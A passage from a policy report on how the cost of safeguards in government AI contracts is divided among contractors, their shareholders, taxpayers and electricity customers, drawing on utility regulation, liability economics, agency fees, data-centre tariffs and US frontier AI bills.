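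The government has since made such limits harder to enforce in military systems. Under a memorandum described in the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), agencies must ensure that nobody can "disable, degrade, or modify" an AI system that US forces depend on without prior approval. This makes sense for a commander who needs the system to work during an operation, but it could also stop a supplier from quickly restricting a model that turns out to be dangerous. A supplier that wants usage limits therefore has to negotiate them before it signs, when refusing the contract costs it only the expected profit.

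### How a utility regulator charges the owners

Electricity and gas utilities are usually local monopolies, so a regulator sets their prices. In simplified form, it adds up what the utility may collect from its customers each year:

Permitted revenue = operating costs + depreciation + taxes + rate of return × rate base

The rate base is the value of the pipes, power lines and other assets on which investors may earn a return. If a utility spends $100 million on a pipeline that will last 50 years and on which it may earn 8 percent a year, customers pay $2 million in depreciation and $8 million in return in the first year, before taxes. If the regulator disallows the pipeline, customers pay nothing for it, and the owners get neither the $100 million back nor a return on it.

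The main test for a disallowance is the prudence review. It works roughly as follows.

1. The utility asks to recover a cost and has to show that the cost was reasonable.
2. Consumer groups and the regulator's staff examine its records and question its managers.
3. The regulator asks what a competent manager would have done with the information that was available at the time. A decision can be prudent even if it turned out badly.
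4. If the utility acted imprudently, the regulator works out what a prudent utility would have spent and disallows the difference.

Suppose a utility spends $100 million on emergency repairs that would have cost $60 million if it had inspected its pipes on time. Customers pay $60 million because they would have needed those repairs anyway, and shareholders pay the other $40 million.

A utility's customers, rather than its shareholders, normally pay for safety work, because they benefit from safe pipes and because a utility that couldn't recover the cost would have a reason to delay the work. Shareholders are more likely to pay if customers have already paid for the same work, if the utility is correcting its own neglect, or if the regulator uses the spending as a penalty. An agency that adds testing duties to an AI contract could apply the same idea by paying for new tests but not for tests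 the supplier had already promised.

A regulator can also stop a utility from charging customers for damages it pays to others. In 2017, the California Public Utilities Commission refused to let San Diego Gas & Electric charge customers for $379 million in costs from 2007 wildfires, because the company had not managed its equipment prudently.

California has since used a milder measure. A 2019 law let its three large electricity utilities recover the first $5 billion they spent on wildfire safety, but without the usual profit for shareholders. If shareholders provide half of the money and would normally earn 10 percent on it, they give up about $50 million in the first year for each $1 billion spent. The law also made prudence reviews easier for utilities with a state safety certificate, because the commission presumes they acted reasonably unless somebody raises serious doubt.

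### PG&E and the San Bruno explosion

On 9 September 2010, a gas pipeline owned by Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) exploded in San Bruno, near San Francisco. The explosion killed eight people and destroyed 38 homes. Federal investigators found that the section had defective welds dating from 1956, and that PG&E had wrongly recorded it as seamless pipe. The company took 95 minutes to stop the flow of gas.

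PG&E then had to test or replace many other pipes. In December 2012, the state commission divided the cost partly by the pipes' age. PG&E could charge customers for testing very old pipes, installed before the industry expected such tests. Shareholders had to pay for tests on pipes from 1956 onwards if PG&E had no record of an earlier test, because it should have tested them and kept the records at the time. The same question arose in the dispute over CMMC's costs, where contractors wanted to count safeguards they had promised years before.

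In April 2015, the commission imposed a further penalty of $1.6 billion for more than 2,400 violations.

| What PG&E's shareholders had to fund | Amount |
|---|---|
| Gas pipeline safety work | $850 million |
| Credits on gas customers' bills | $400 million |
| Fine paid to the state | $300 million |
| Other safety remedies | About $50 million |
| Total | $1.6 billion |

The total was more than the parent company's 2014 profit of about $1.4 billion. The company sold new shares to help cover the costs it couldn't recover, which left existing shareholders with a smaller part of the business.

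At least $689 million of the $850 million had to be spent on long-lived assets such as pipes. The commission kept these assets out of the rate base, so customers use them but never pay for them or for a return on them.

The commission's judges had first proposed a $1.4 billion penalty, including a $950 million fine. The final decision cost shareholders $200 million more but cut the fine to $300 million. Gas customers benefited because a fine goes into the state budget, while the bill credits and pipeline work saved them up to $1.25 billion, or 78 percent of the final penalty.

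It is less clear that the $850 million made the pipes safer. The commission later subtracted it from what PG&E could charge for its approved gas programme, much of which the company would have had to do anyway, so the main effect was probably to change who paid for the work. An agency that makes an AI contractor fund its own repairs after a failure should likewise check whether it is getting additional safeguards or only a lower bill, which is worth having but doesn't reduce the risk of another failure.

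### When owners recover the cost later

A regulator can keep a disallowed cost out of a utility's prices for decades, but an agency that buys AI cannot stop a supplier from including such a cost in its next bid.

As in the auction examples, a supplier can pass on most of a cost that its rivals share, such as a new testing duty that every bidder underestimated. But a penalty for false statements falls only on the firm that made them, and if that firm raises its price to recover the money, it will probably lose the contract. Owners are therefore more likely to bear the cost of penalties than the ordinary costs of compliance.

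Investors can also protect themselves in advance by paying less for shares. If a share pays $8 a year and investors want a return of 8 percent, they will pay $100 for it. If they come to expect penalties and unrecovered safety costs of $1 a share each year, the expected payment falls to $7 and the share is worth $87.50. Existing owners lose $12.50 a share, while new buyers still earn 8 percent.

The public may pay when the company needs to raise new money. Investors won't fund a project that earns 7 percent if they can get 8 percent elsewhere at the same risk. A utility would then ask its regulator for a higher permitted return, and a contractor would demand a higher profit. For a utility with $10 billion of shareholders' money, one additional percentage point costs customers $100 million a year before tax. In less than nine years, the total would exceed the savings from a single $850 million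 disallowance.

This is a good argument against unpredictable disallowances, which are a risk even for well-run firms. It is much weaker against penalties for misconduct, because a regulator can refuse to raise the permitted return for a risk that competent managers could have avoided, and investors can move their money to better-managed firms.

### When the harm is larger than the firm

Limited liability means that shareholders can lose what they invested but normally don't have to pay the company's remaining debts. A firm that can't pay in full for the harm it causes is judgment-proof. In 1986, the legal economist Steven Shavell showed how this weakens the incentive to take care, which he called the judgment-proof problem.

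Suppose a failure of the document tool would leak veterans' records and cause them $10 million of harm. A $100,000 safeguard would reduce the chance of such a failure from 3 percent to 1 percent. It would therefore reduce expected harm by 2 percent of $10 million, or $200,000. That is more than the safeguard costs, so it is worth buying.

But a company with only $1 million in assets can't lose more than that. For its owners, the safeguard prevents an expected loss of only $20,000, so they are better off without it. If the company has to pay for all the harm it causes, whether or not it was careless, the safeguard is worth its price to the owners only if the company has at least $5 million to lose.

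The result improves if the company is liable only when it was negligent. Installing the safeguard then removes its liability altogether, instead of only making a payment less likely. Without the safeguard, its expected loss is 3 percent of its assets, so it would spend the $100,000 if it had at least about $3.3 million in assets. A clear standard of care can therefore lead some firms to install the safeguard when the size of the damages alone would not, though the company with $1 million still wouldn't install it.

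Contracts can create the same problem on purpose. GSA caps the cost of removing a rejected system at 25 percent of the order. The cap helps small firms bid, but it also reduces what they lose if they skimp on tests.

Large companies can become judgment-proof too. PG&E filed for bankruptcy in January 2019 with potential wildfire liabilities of more than $30 billion. Charging its shareholders $1.6 billion four years earlier had not made the company safe. Under the settlement, a trust for victims of the fires PG&E had caused received $13.5 billion, half of it in the company's shares. The trust has paid victims about 70 percent of their approved claims, so people who had lost their homes bore part of the cost themselves. For several years, their compensation also depended on PG&E's share price.

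Agencies can reduce this problem by requiring a supplier to hold enough assets or insurance before it signs. If the insurer can check the safeguards, it will charge a careful company less, which restores some of the incentive to be careful. If it can't, careful and careless companies pay the same premium and the incentive is still missing. Either way, every bidder has to pay a premium, and much of that cost is likely to be passed on to the agency in the price.

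## When the public pays: subsidies, public testing, regulator fees and electricity bills

Taxpayers and electricity customers also pay for AI safeguards in ways that don't appear in a contract price. States give contractors grants, governments test models and run regulators, and utilities recover the cost of power lines for data centres through electricity rates.

### Grants and loans for contractors

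Several US states help small manufacturers pay for the defence department's cybersecurity certification (CMMC), although the department suspended most outside assessments in July 2026. CSIS named schemes in Connecticut, Massachusetts and Oregon, all of which accept CMMC compliance as a reason for a grant. Taxpayers in these states therefore help pay for security that mainly protects federal information.

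In 2021, Connecticut offered to pay up to half the cost of assessing a manufacturer's digital readiness, according to the Office of Governor Lamont's *Governor Lamont Announces Funding for New Initiatives Strengthening Connecticut Manufacturing Sector* (2021). The state's technology centre, CCAT, now offers up to $35,000 in matching funds for cybersecurity assessments and CMMC adoption. The maximum is 34 percent of the defence department's $102,000 estimate for a small firm's first assessment, but 6 percent of the SBA's highest figure for total costs. Firms must also spend their own money to get the funds.

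The firms that most need help may not qualify. According to CompassMSP, an IT services company, an applicant must have been registered with the state for at least three years, employ between 3 and 300 people there and earn more than half its revenue from manufacturing or related services. The first condition excludes start-ups, and the last excludes the 200-person software company. The state has some reason to prefer older firms because they are less likely to take a grant and then close, but they are also more likely to have other customers to spread the cost across.

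Part of a grant can go to the assessor through higher fees. If the supply elasticity of assessments is 0.5 and the demand elasticity is 1, assessors in a competitive market would get $2,000 of every $3,000 in grants. Connecticut is probably too small to affect fees much in a national market. A federal grant for every small supplier could raise them, at least until more assessors qualified. It would also cost $4.2 billion, at $35,000 for each of the 120,000 small firms in the SBA's estimate.

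CSIS proposed that the SBA offer ten-year loans for one-time compliance expenses. A firm that borrowed $300,000 at 5 percent interest to build a secure network would repay about $38,900 a year. This would help a newcomer that can't raise $300,000 before it has won a contract. A ten-year loan suits a network better than a certificate, which lasts only three years, because a firm would still be repaying the loan for its first certificate when it bought its fourth.

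A loan lets the firm pay later, and the repayment terms determine who bears the cost. CSIS suggested building repayments into contract rates, so the defence department would gradually cover them through the prices it pays. It also suggested forgiving loans to firms that met performance targets, which would turn the loans into grants from taxpayers. A borrower that never won a contract would have to repay the money from its other business, and if it went bankrupt, taxpayers would lose what it still owed.

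### The EU's relief for small firms

The EU's AI Act reduces what small firms pay. If an outside body has to assess a high-risk system, the body's fee must take account of the provider's size. Small firms also get priority access to regulatory sandboxes, where they can test a system under a regulator's supervision before selling it. Access is free except for unusual costs, so taxpayers fund most of the supervision and the firm pays its own engineers.

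The EU counts a firm as small or medium-sized if it has fewer than 250 employees and either a turnover of at most €50 million or a balance sheet of at most €43 million. A firm near the employee limit could lose its relief by hiring one more person. In May 2026, EU negotiators agreed to extend several of the measures, where appropriate, to "small mid-cap" companies (Council of the European Union, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2026). These companies have fewer than 750 employees and either a turnover of at most €150 million or a balance sheet of at most €129 million. The change raises the threshold to a size at which firms can more easily bear a fixed cost.

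The negotiators also changed a training duty. The original Act required companies to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough for their work. The agreed text requires companies to support that learning, and asks the European Commission and national governments to help with training opportunities and information. Some of the cost therefore moves from firms to taxpayers, though companies may also do less training.

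Lower assessment fees help only firms that need an outside assessor, and providers of most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act can assess their own systems. The Act doesn't create a fund to replace the income that outside assessors lose by charging small applicants less. Assessors may charge larger customers more, in which case those customers and their own customers would pay for the discount. They may also give small applicants low priority, and a lower fee is little help to a firm if the assessment starts too late to meet a contract deadline.

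### Public bodies that test models

The US and UK governments both evaluate advanced AI models, the US through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, and the UK through the AI Security Institute. Both institutes look mainly for dangerous capabilities, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and for ways around a model's safeguards.

The British institute had about £66 million a year in 2025, and Congress set aside up to $10 million for CAISI's predecessor in fiscal year 2024. Taxpayers provide this money. The institutes' voluntary agreements with developers have covered access to models rather than payment for tests. Developers still pay their engineers to set up the access and answer the testers' questions.

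Public testing can avoid duplicate work. Suppose 100 contractors rent the same model and each spends $20,000 testing its resistance to misuse. Together they spend $2 million, much of it on the same tests. A public institute could run the shared tests once and publish the results. The British institute also gives away its testing software, Inspect, which saves firms from building their own. But neither institute can test whether the document tool reads a veteran's claim correctly, because that depends on the company's software and the department's forms, so the company still has to pay for that testing.

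A public tester also needs enough staff. In June 2026, OpenAI proposed that CAISI evaluate frontier models, the most advanced ones, before release. The Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, criticised the plan in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) because CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. The strength of the requirement would therefore depend on CAISI's capacity to finish its evaluations on time.

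Suppose a proper evaluation takes six specialists eight weeks, so one team can do about six a year. If five developers each release a major update every month, CAISI needs ten teams, or 60 specialists, to test all 60 updates each year. With 30 specialists, it can test only half, and the developers may release the other half without a finished evaluation. Congress would save 30 salaries, and users and bystanders would bear the risk from those releases.

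Hiring those specialists is difficult because AI companies pay far more than the ordinary federal pay scale. A House committee advanced a bill in June 2026 that would put CAISI into law and authorise funding for it, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). CAISI couldn't use that funding to hire anyone until Congress also passed an appropriation, which it usually has to renew every year.

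### Regulators funded by the companies they regulate

Congress could charge AI developers for their own oversight, as it does drug companies and nuclear operators.

| | Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) |
|---|---|---|
| Industry's share of the budget | Nearly half of the whole agency's budget | Most of it, by law |
| Charge for a review | About $4.68 million for a new drug application with clinical data, in fiscal year 2026 | $318 per hour of staff time, in fiscal year 2025 |
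| Regular charge | About $442,000 a year for each marketed prescription product, up to a limit | More than $5 million a year for each operating power reactor |
| Relief | Waiver for a small company's first application | $148 per hour for applicants with advanced reactor designs |

Drug fees began in 1992, when companies were complaining about long waits for approval. The companies agreed to pay for more reviewers, and the FDA agreed to performance goals. GAO found in 2002 that the median approval time for standard new drugs had fallen from about 27 months in 1993 to about 14 months in 2001. The additional reviewers probably explain much of the fall, but the FDA was also working to new deadlines, and the figures don't separate the two effects.

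The evidence on safety is mixed. GAO found that the share of new drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons rose from about 3.1 percent in the eight years before the fees to about 3.5 percent in the eight years after, a difference that could easily be chance with so few withdrawals. But in 2008, the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found that drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline were several times as likely to be withdrawn for safety reasons as drugs approved at other times. FDA staff disputed some of the data. If the finding is right, the danger comes from reviewers rushing to meet a deadline, which could also happen at a tax-funded agency.

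Faster reviews also help patients. The economist Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated that quicker access to drugs under the fee system saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, while drugs that were later withdrawn caused the loss of at most about 56,000. The comparison depends on how much good the new drugs did, and an AI regulator can't assume that an earlier release will save lives. But the estimates do suggest that the harm from a regulator's delay should be counted along with its financial costs.

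The fees give drug companies influence because the FDA negotiates its performance goals with them every five years. Congress could avoid some of that influence by setting an AI regulator's deadlines itself and charging developers whatever it cost to meet them. It could also keep a model off the market when the regulator misses a deadline, as happens with drugs when the FDA runs late. Under OpenAI's proposal, the model could go on sale in that case.

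Nuclear fees work more like a cost-reimbursement contract. An applicant pays for each hour the NRC's staff spend on its design, so it bears the cost if the review is slow. Congress sets the agency's budget, so the staff don't earn more by taking longer, but the agency has less financial reason to hurry than it would under a flat fee. In May 2025, President Trump ordered the NRC to set fixed deadlines, including 18 months for new reactor applications, and to cap the hourly fees it can recover. A cap moves the risk of a long review from the applicant to the regulator, which may then be tempted to leave out difficult checks, as a contractor with a fixed price may be.

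It is harder to tell whether nuclear fees have compromised reviews. The commission rejected an application from the reactor developer Oklo in 2022, so paying for a review doesn't guarantee approval. But reactor reviews are slow for many reasons, including complex designs and the commission's own rules, and there is no group of similar tax-funded reviews to compare them with.

For large AI developers, the fee would be small. If five companies shared a $100 million budget equally, each would pay $20 million a year, or about 0.03 percent of Anthropic's revenue at its recently reported pace. Like other fixed costs, the fee would probably fall mostly on shareholders. Charging every developer the same fee would be a serious barrier for new ones. A fee based on revenue would avoid that, but developers could pass more of it on to customers because it would rise with sales.

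### How the US frontier AI bills would pay for oversight

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three major bills on frontier AI that members of Congress had proposed by December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The bills differ in who would examine the models, which largely determines how much public money they would need.

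The FRONTIER Act would rely on private examiners. Under the July 2026 version, large developers would need an independent compliance audit every year (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Very large developers would also have to retain an independent verification organisation, a licensed private body with continuous access to their records. A developer would be "large" if it had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over 36 months. It would be "very large" if it had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion over the same period. Developers would initially pay for most of the examination, and a company with $10 billion to spend on development could easily afford it.

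They would also choose the organisations that examine them, which creates the same conflict of interest as the voluntary audits under the White House accord. The July bill tried to limit this with licences, conflict-of-interest rules and an annual GAO report on whether the verifiers were independent of the industry. The government would still have to write the rules, issue the licences and read the reports. The bill gave this work to a new under secretary, who would have had 180 days to finish the main regulations.

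According to the LessWrong essay *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, the July bill authorised no money for the office, gave it no special power to hire experts and allowed it to charge only very limited fees. An earlier draft from June, the Great American AI Act, would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029 and let it collect fees from verification organisations and large developers, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*. The draft would also have let CAISI pay technical experts more than the normal federal scale. The July bill kept most of the draft's duties but dropped most of the money. Trahan has since revised the July text that the essay criticises.

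Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, announced on 3 December, would go further than FRONTIER by requiring approval before a developer can release an advanced model. It also relies on independent verification organisations. Even if developers pay these organisations, the licensing office would need staff who can judge the verifiers' work. A staff shortage would have a different effect than under OpenAI's proposal, because developers would lose revenue while waiting for approval and so have reason to lobby for a larger budget for the office.

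The SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft, would need the most public staff. As Hashim and colleagues described it, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used or released them. Developers would therefore not choose their own examiners. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) included civil penalties but no budget or fee. Taxpayers would pay for the evaluators unless Congress added a charge on developers.

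Penalties are a poor way to fund any of these offices. Under the July version of FRONTIER, a developer could owe up to $1 million per violation per day, but a regulator that depended on penalties would run short of money when companies obeyed the law.

The Institute for Security and Technology suggested that government assessments could be faster and more independent than those from a new private market, because there are only about five frontier developers. Competing private verifiers would each have to train specialists and build secure access to the same few companies' models. The case for private verifiers would be stronger if the number of developers grew or if the government couldn't pay enough to recruit its own experts.

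### Data centres and the electricity bill

AI data centres use so much power that utilities often have to build substations, lines and power plants for them. A utility normally adds a new line to its rate base, so its customers pay for it. The utility charges the data centre directly for some equipment. But upgrades elsewhere on the network may benefit several customers, so regulators have to decide how to divide the cost.

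Customers also pay for security and reliability standards through their electricity bills. Utilities must protect important control centres and substations from cyberattacks and can include prudent spending on this in their rates. In 2023, federal regulators also let utilities treat some voluntary cybersecurity spending as an asset that earns a return, so customers pay for the protection and for a profit on it. Data centres create new reliability costs. In July 2024, a fault on a power line in northern Virginia led about 60 data centres to switch to backup power at almost the same time, which removed roughly 1,500 megawatts of demand from the grid. Who pays for equipment to prevent such sudden swings depends on whether it is on the data centre's side of the meter or the utility's.

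Most of these costs come from the growth of AI rather than from safety requirements. A second model that checks every document uses some extra electricity, but the data centre would need its substation anyway.

The main danger for households is that a utility builds for a data centre that then uses less power than expected. Suppose a utility spends $500 million on lines and substations for a 500-megawatt data centre. The equipment lasts 40 years and the regulator permits a return of 8 percent. In the first year, the utility must collect $12.5 million for depreciation and $40 million for the return, a total of $52.5 million before taxes and maintenance. It sets the data centre's charge at $105,000 per megawatt to recover this amount, and one million households cover any shortfall.

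| What happens | Data centre pays | Each household pays |
|---|---|---|
| It uses all 500 megawatts | $52.5 million | $0 |
| It uses 200 megawatts, with no minimum charge | $21.0 million | $31.50 |
| It uses 200 megawatts, with an 85 percent minimum charge | $44.6 million | $7.88 |

The 85 percent minimum comes from a real tariff. In July 2025, Ohio's regulator required new large data centres served by the utility AEP Ohio to pay for at least 85 percent of the power they subscribe to, even if they use less, for up to 12 years. They must also prove they can pay, and they owe a fee if they cancel. After the decision, the total capacity of data-centre projects waiting to connect fell from about 30,000 megawatts to 13,000. Some developers had probably asked for more power than they needed, or asked several utilities to supply the same project. The tariff may therefore have saved households money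 by preventing unnecessary construction, as well as by changing how construction costs are divided.

Virginia's regulator approved similar rules for Dominion Energy in November 2025, to start in 2027. Customers with a demand of at least 25 megawatts will sign 14-year contracts and pay for at least 85 percent of their contracted demand for transmission and distribution, and at least 60 percent for generation. These contracts are much shorter than the life of the equipment. If the data centre in the example left after 12 years, the utility would still have $350 million to recover, and each household would owe $40.50 the following year unless another large customer took over the connection.

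Such tariffs also don't prevent data centres from raising the market price of power. PJM, which runs the grid in 13 eastern and midwestern states and Washington, D.C., holds auctions to pay power plants for being available when demand is highest. Its independent market monitor attributed $9.3 billion of the $14.7 billion cost of the 2025–26 auction to existing and expected data centres. Every buyer in the region pays the higher price, so households can pay more even if data centres pay for their own lines.

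Several companies have promised to protect households from higher electricity bills. In January 2026, Microsoft said it would ask to pay electricity rates high enough to cover its costs. In February, Anthropic promised to pay for the grid upgrades its data centres need, and to estimate and cover the data centres' effect on power prices. That effect is hard to estimate because nobody can observe what prices would have been without the data centres. In March, large AI and cloud companies signed a White House pledge to pay for the power and infrastructure their data centres need, even if they don't end up using it. The pledge is voluntary, so it protects households only once regulators and utilities put it into rates and contracts.

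Federal officials have also moved towards charging data centres directly. In October 2025, the energy secretary asked federal energy regulators to write connection rules for users above 20 megawatts, and proposed that these users pay in full for the network upgrades they require. In December, the regulators ordered PJM to write clearer rules for data centres that connect beside a power plant. Senator Mark Kelly has proposed that companies, rather than local utilities, fund new energy infrastructure for data centres, according to Roll Call's *AI rush prompts raft of guardrail proposals* (2025).

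If data centres pay the full cost, they may pass it on. A cloud company can include it in the price of computing, an AI developer in the price of its model, and the 200-person company in its next bid. Taxpayers may then pay part of the cost that electricity customers were spared, with the company's private customers also paying a share.

### Harm that no budget includes

When nobody funds a safeguard, the people it would have protected may bear the harm. In 2015, the US government discovered that hackers had stolen background-check records on 21.5 million people from its personnel office. The hackers had used login details stolen from a contractor, and the office had been slow to require a second proof of identity at login. Its inspector general had warned of weak security for years. The government and the contractor later agreed to a $63 million settlement, less than $3 for each person affected.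 Only people who could prove a financial loss could claim a share, so most got nothing for the lasting risk that a foreign government might use their secrets against them.

A closer example to the document tool is the software that Michigan's unemployment agency began using in 2013. It came from private contractors and could accuse people of fraud without any employee checking the case. The state later reviewed about 22,000 of these automated decisions and found 93 percent wrong. People had to repay benefits with penalties of up to four times the amount, and some went bankrupt after the state took money from their wages and tax refunds.

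Michigan refunded about $21 million and later agreed to a $20 million settlement, so its taxpayers eventually paid part of the cost. Having a trained employee check each of the 22,000 cases before the letters went out would have cost about $1.1 million, assuming an hour per case at $50 an hour.

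## The arguments for each way of dividing the cost

Checks by employees, costing about $1.1 million, would have made Michigan's benefits software much safer. People who agree on that may still disagree about whether the software's suppliers, their owners or the state's taxpayers should have paid. Some arguments are about fairness, meaning who has good reason to bear the cost. Others are about efficiency, meaning which rule gets worthwhile safeguards built at the lowest total cost.

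### Contractors should pay

The fairness argument is:

1. A firm that supplies an AI system exposes other people to the risk that it fails.
2. Whoever creates a risk should bear the cost of reducing it.
3. The contractor should therefore pay for the safeguards.

The second premise extends the polluter-pays principle. Under the OECD's *Guiding Principles Concerning the International Economic Aspects of Environmental Policies* (1972), polluters bear the cost of the pollution controls that public authorities decide on. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, wanted the prices of polluters' goods to reflect this cost, so customers could end up paying it instead of the polluters.

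Making the department that buys an AI tool pay for its safeguards gives it a reason to choose the cheapest option overall. Suppose a document tool costs $1 million without safeguards and $1.2 million with them, while clerks could do the same work for $1.1 million. A department that pays the full price will hire the clerks. If another budget pays for the safeguards, the department will buy the tool, and the public will spend $100,000 more than necessary.

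For the same reason, the OECD's *The Implementation of the Polluter-Pays Principle* (1974) advised governments not to subsidise pollution control as a general rule. It accepted aid for industries in severe difficulty if the aid was selective and had an end date set in advance, and it was less strict about aid for experiments with new technology. By this standard, a government could give small suppliers facing a sudden new duty a two-year grant but not a permanent one.

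Some writers on AI defend a related rule, that developers should pay for the harm their systems cause. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil proposed strict liability, which applies even to a developer that took reasonable care. Under ordinary negligence law, he argued, a developer that runs all the standard tests will probably escape liability, even if its engineers know that the safeguards are likely to fail. In *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm*, Tsalidis (2026) supports strict liability for catastrophes caused by the most powerful systems. The legal scholar Ramakrishnan gives a qualified defence of negligence instead. Strict liability lets the developer choose its safeguards, whereas a procurement clause lists them, so someone could support one without supporting the other.

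Several parties create the risk together, which weakens the fairness argument. The developer trained the model, the 200-person company connected it to veterans' files, and the department decided to use it on benefit claims. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) makes the same point about AI agents, where the model maker, the cloud provider, the company that deployed the agent and the user might each be partly responsible. The fairness argument therefore supports charging the contractor a share of the cost but doesn't show how large that share should be.

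The efficiency argument comes from the legal scholar Guido Calabresi, who developed it for accident law in the 1960s and 1970s:

1. Society loses least when the party that can prevent a harm most cheaply does so.
2. A party looks harder for cheap ways to prevent harm if it has to pay.
3. The contractor can prevent failures of its product more cheaply than anyone else.
4. The contractor should therefore pay.

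Lawyers call the party in the first premise the least-cost avoider. The third premise is often false for a company that rents its model from a developer. Suppose 200 contractors rent a model that sometimes invents case numbers. The developer could fix this for $1 million, while separate filters would cost the contractors $40,000 each, or $8 million in total. The online essay *Principles For Product Liability (With Application To AI)* explains more generally that a central design change happens once and saves every user from having to take constant care.

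Other failures have a different least-cost avoider. If the company's own software cuts off the last page of a claim form, the company can repair the fault most cheaply, and the developer may never see it. If claims officers accept every answer without reading it, the department can train them. The Cato Institute's *AI Providers Should Not Be Liable for Users’ Securities Violations* similarly argues that a broker using a general-purpose model is better placed than the model's developer to prevent breaches of securities law, because the broker can have its own compliance team.

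Reasonable people will sometimes disagree about who could have prevented a harm most cheaply. *Mapping AI Policy* (2026), a working paper from the think tank LawAI, gives the example of a user who relies on false medical information from an AI system. The developer could have trained the model to be more cautious, the deployer could have added warnings, the platform could have labelled the content, and the user could have checked it.

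Calabresi's fallback for such cases was to put the cost on whoever can most easily get the right party to act. This counts against making a small prime contractor responsible for its developer. GSA's March 2026 draft, *Proposed Government AI System Terms and Conditions*, made the contractor responsible even for providers that were not its subcontractors, although GSA has far more influence over a large developer than a small contractor does.

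A contractor that can't inspect a model can still test the model's answers on its own documents and rent a different model if the answers are poor. It can do both at the lowest cost of any party, so the efficiency argument supports charging it for them. The "best efforts" standard in GSA's final clause comes close to this division.

### Shareholders should pay

1. Shareholders receive the profit from selling an AI system.
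2. They control the firm, through its directors, and so decide how much it spends on safety.
3. They can spread a loss over many investments, while a person whose benefits are wrongly stopped can't.
4. The cost of safety should therefore come out of profit.

Few people defend this as a general rule for public contracts. Utility regulators apply a similar rule when a company has neglected its safety work, as California's commission did with PG&E. Weil also wants AI developers to treat risks to other people as they would treat threats to their own profits.

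Calabresi complained in 1961 that "risk distribution" could mean several things. Geistfeld, in *Risk Distribution and the Law of Torts*, lists three meanings, which are the effect of liability on how society uses its resources, the spreading of losses, and a desirable distribution of wealth. The argument for charging shareholders relies on all three, but not all of them support charging shareholders.

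If the aim is to spread losses, taxpayers are better placed than shareholders to bear them. A $600,000 cost is less than half a cent for each of the roughly 150 million US households and individuals who file income tax returns, whereas the founders of a 200-person company may have most of their savings in it. The third premise is true of investors in large listed companies, who can own small stakes in hundreds of firms but have little control over any one of them. The second and third premises therefore tend to be true of different shareholders.

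A more serious problem is that owners can recover most of a cost by raising their price in the next competition, unless the cost falls on their firm alone. A penalty for a false statement falls on one firm, and the cost of repairing past neglect often does too. Owners' control over the firm is also the best reason to charge them in these cases.

Opponents of making shareholders pay sometimes reply that the cost falls on pensioners. If a listed company lost $100 million and pension funds with 10 million members owned a fifth of its shares, each member would lose $2 on average. A loss that small is no reason to excuse the company, and the same argument would also excuse it from fines for fraud.

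Moving the cost of safety requirements from taxpayers to shareholders may redistribute less wealth than either side of the debate assumes. The richest tenth of US households own nearly nine-tenths of the stock that households hold, according to Federal Reserve estimates, so charging shareholders mostly affects wealthy people. But high earners also pay most of the federal income tax.

### The public should pay

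1. Safeguards in a government AI system benefit people who are not parties to the contract.
2. Some of these safeguards are demands that only the government makes, so they are part of what it buys.
3. The public should pay for what benefits the public, and a buyer should pay for what it orders.
4. Taxpayers should therefore pay for the safeguards.

The contractors who wanted the defence department to promise reimbursement for CMMC certificates held something like this view. The government already follows it in some cases. Toh and Gledhill point out that defence contractors can claim reimbursement for the cost of supplying certified price data, which no private customer requires.

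The first premise is strongest for knowledge that other people can use. Weil wants developers to pay for harm, but accepts that even then they will spend too little on safety research, because they can't charge everyone who benefits from a discovery. He suggests prizes and government subsidies. A published method for detecting invented case numbers would be a public good in this sense, unlike a filter that works only on the department's own forms. The department may still have to buy such a filter under the second premise.

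The second premise needs a test, because firms can describe almost any expense as a government demand. An agency could ask what the company would stop doing if it had no public customers. The company would probably keep encrypting files, since hospitals want that too, but it would drop the separate logs and "eyes off" controls that only the government asked for.

The main objection to full reimbursement is that it gives a firm no financial reason to look for savings, as Laffont and Tirole showed. Prices can also rise when officials can no longer see a contractor's costs. According to Toh and Gledhill, Honeywell doubled the price of an engine for the Chinook helicopter after the government classified the engine as a commercial item, which freed the company from supplying certified data.

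The public can also pay for something that doesn't work. In 2018, the Army hired Microsoft to develop augmented-reality headsets, and later agreed to spend up to $22 billion on them. In 2022, auditors found that officials still hadn't defined the minimum level of acceptance they needed from soldiers. By 2025, the Army had spent $1.5 billion and had not chosen an effective prototype. An agency that pays for an AI safeguard runs the same risk if it doesn't first set the standard the safeguard must meet.

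The other objection is that the public may pay firms to meet duties they already had, which was the main issue in the dispute over CMMC's baseline. Suppose two suppliers each promised $100,000 of access controls, and only one installed them in 2024. If the agency now pays for any missing controls, the supplier that didn't install them receives $100,000 and the one that did receives nothing. Both then have a reason to delay installing the controls they promise next time. The argument for public payment therefore applies only to new duties.

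### Coase's objection that the assignment makes no difference

In *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960), the economist Ronald Coase gave a reason to think that these arguments matter less than they seem to. He discussed a rancher whose cattle trample a neighbour's crops. A third steer would destroy another $3 of crops. If the rancher is liable, he must pay the neighbour $3 in compensation. If he isn't, the neighbour will offer him up to $3 not to add the steer, and he gives up that money if he adds it. The steer costs him $3 whether or not he is liable, so he makes the same decision.

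The same reasoning applies to a filter that costs $100,000 and saves the department $200,000 in losses from wrong decisions. If the company is liable for those losses, it installs the filter because that is cheaper than compensating the department. If it isn't liable, the department can offer it $150,000 to install the filter, and both gain. The company would not install a $250,000 filter under either rule.

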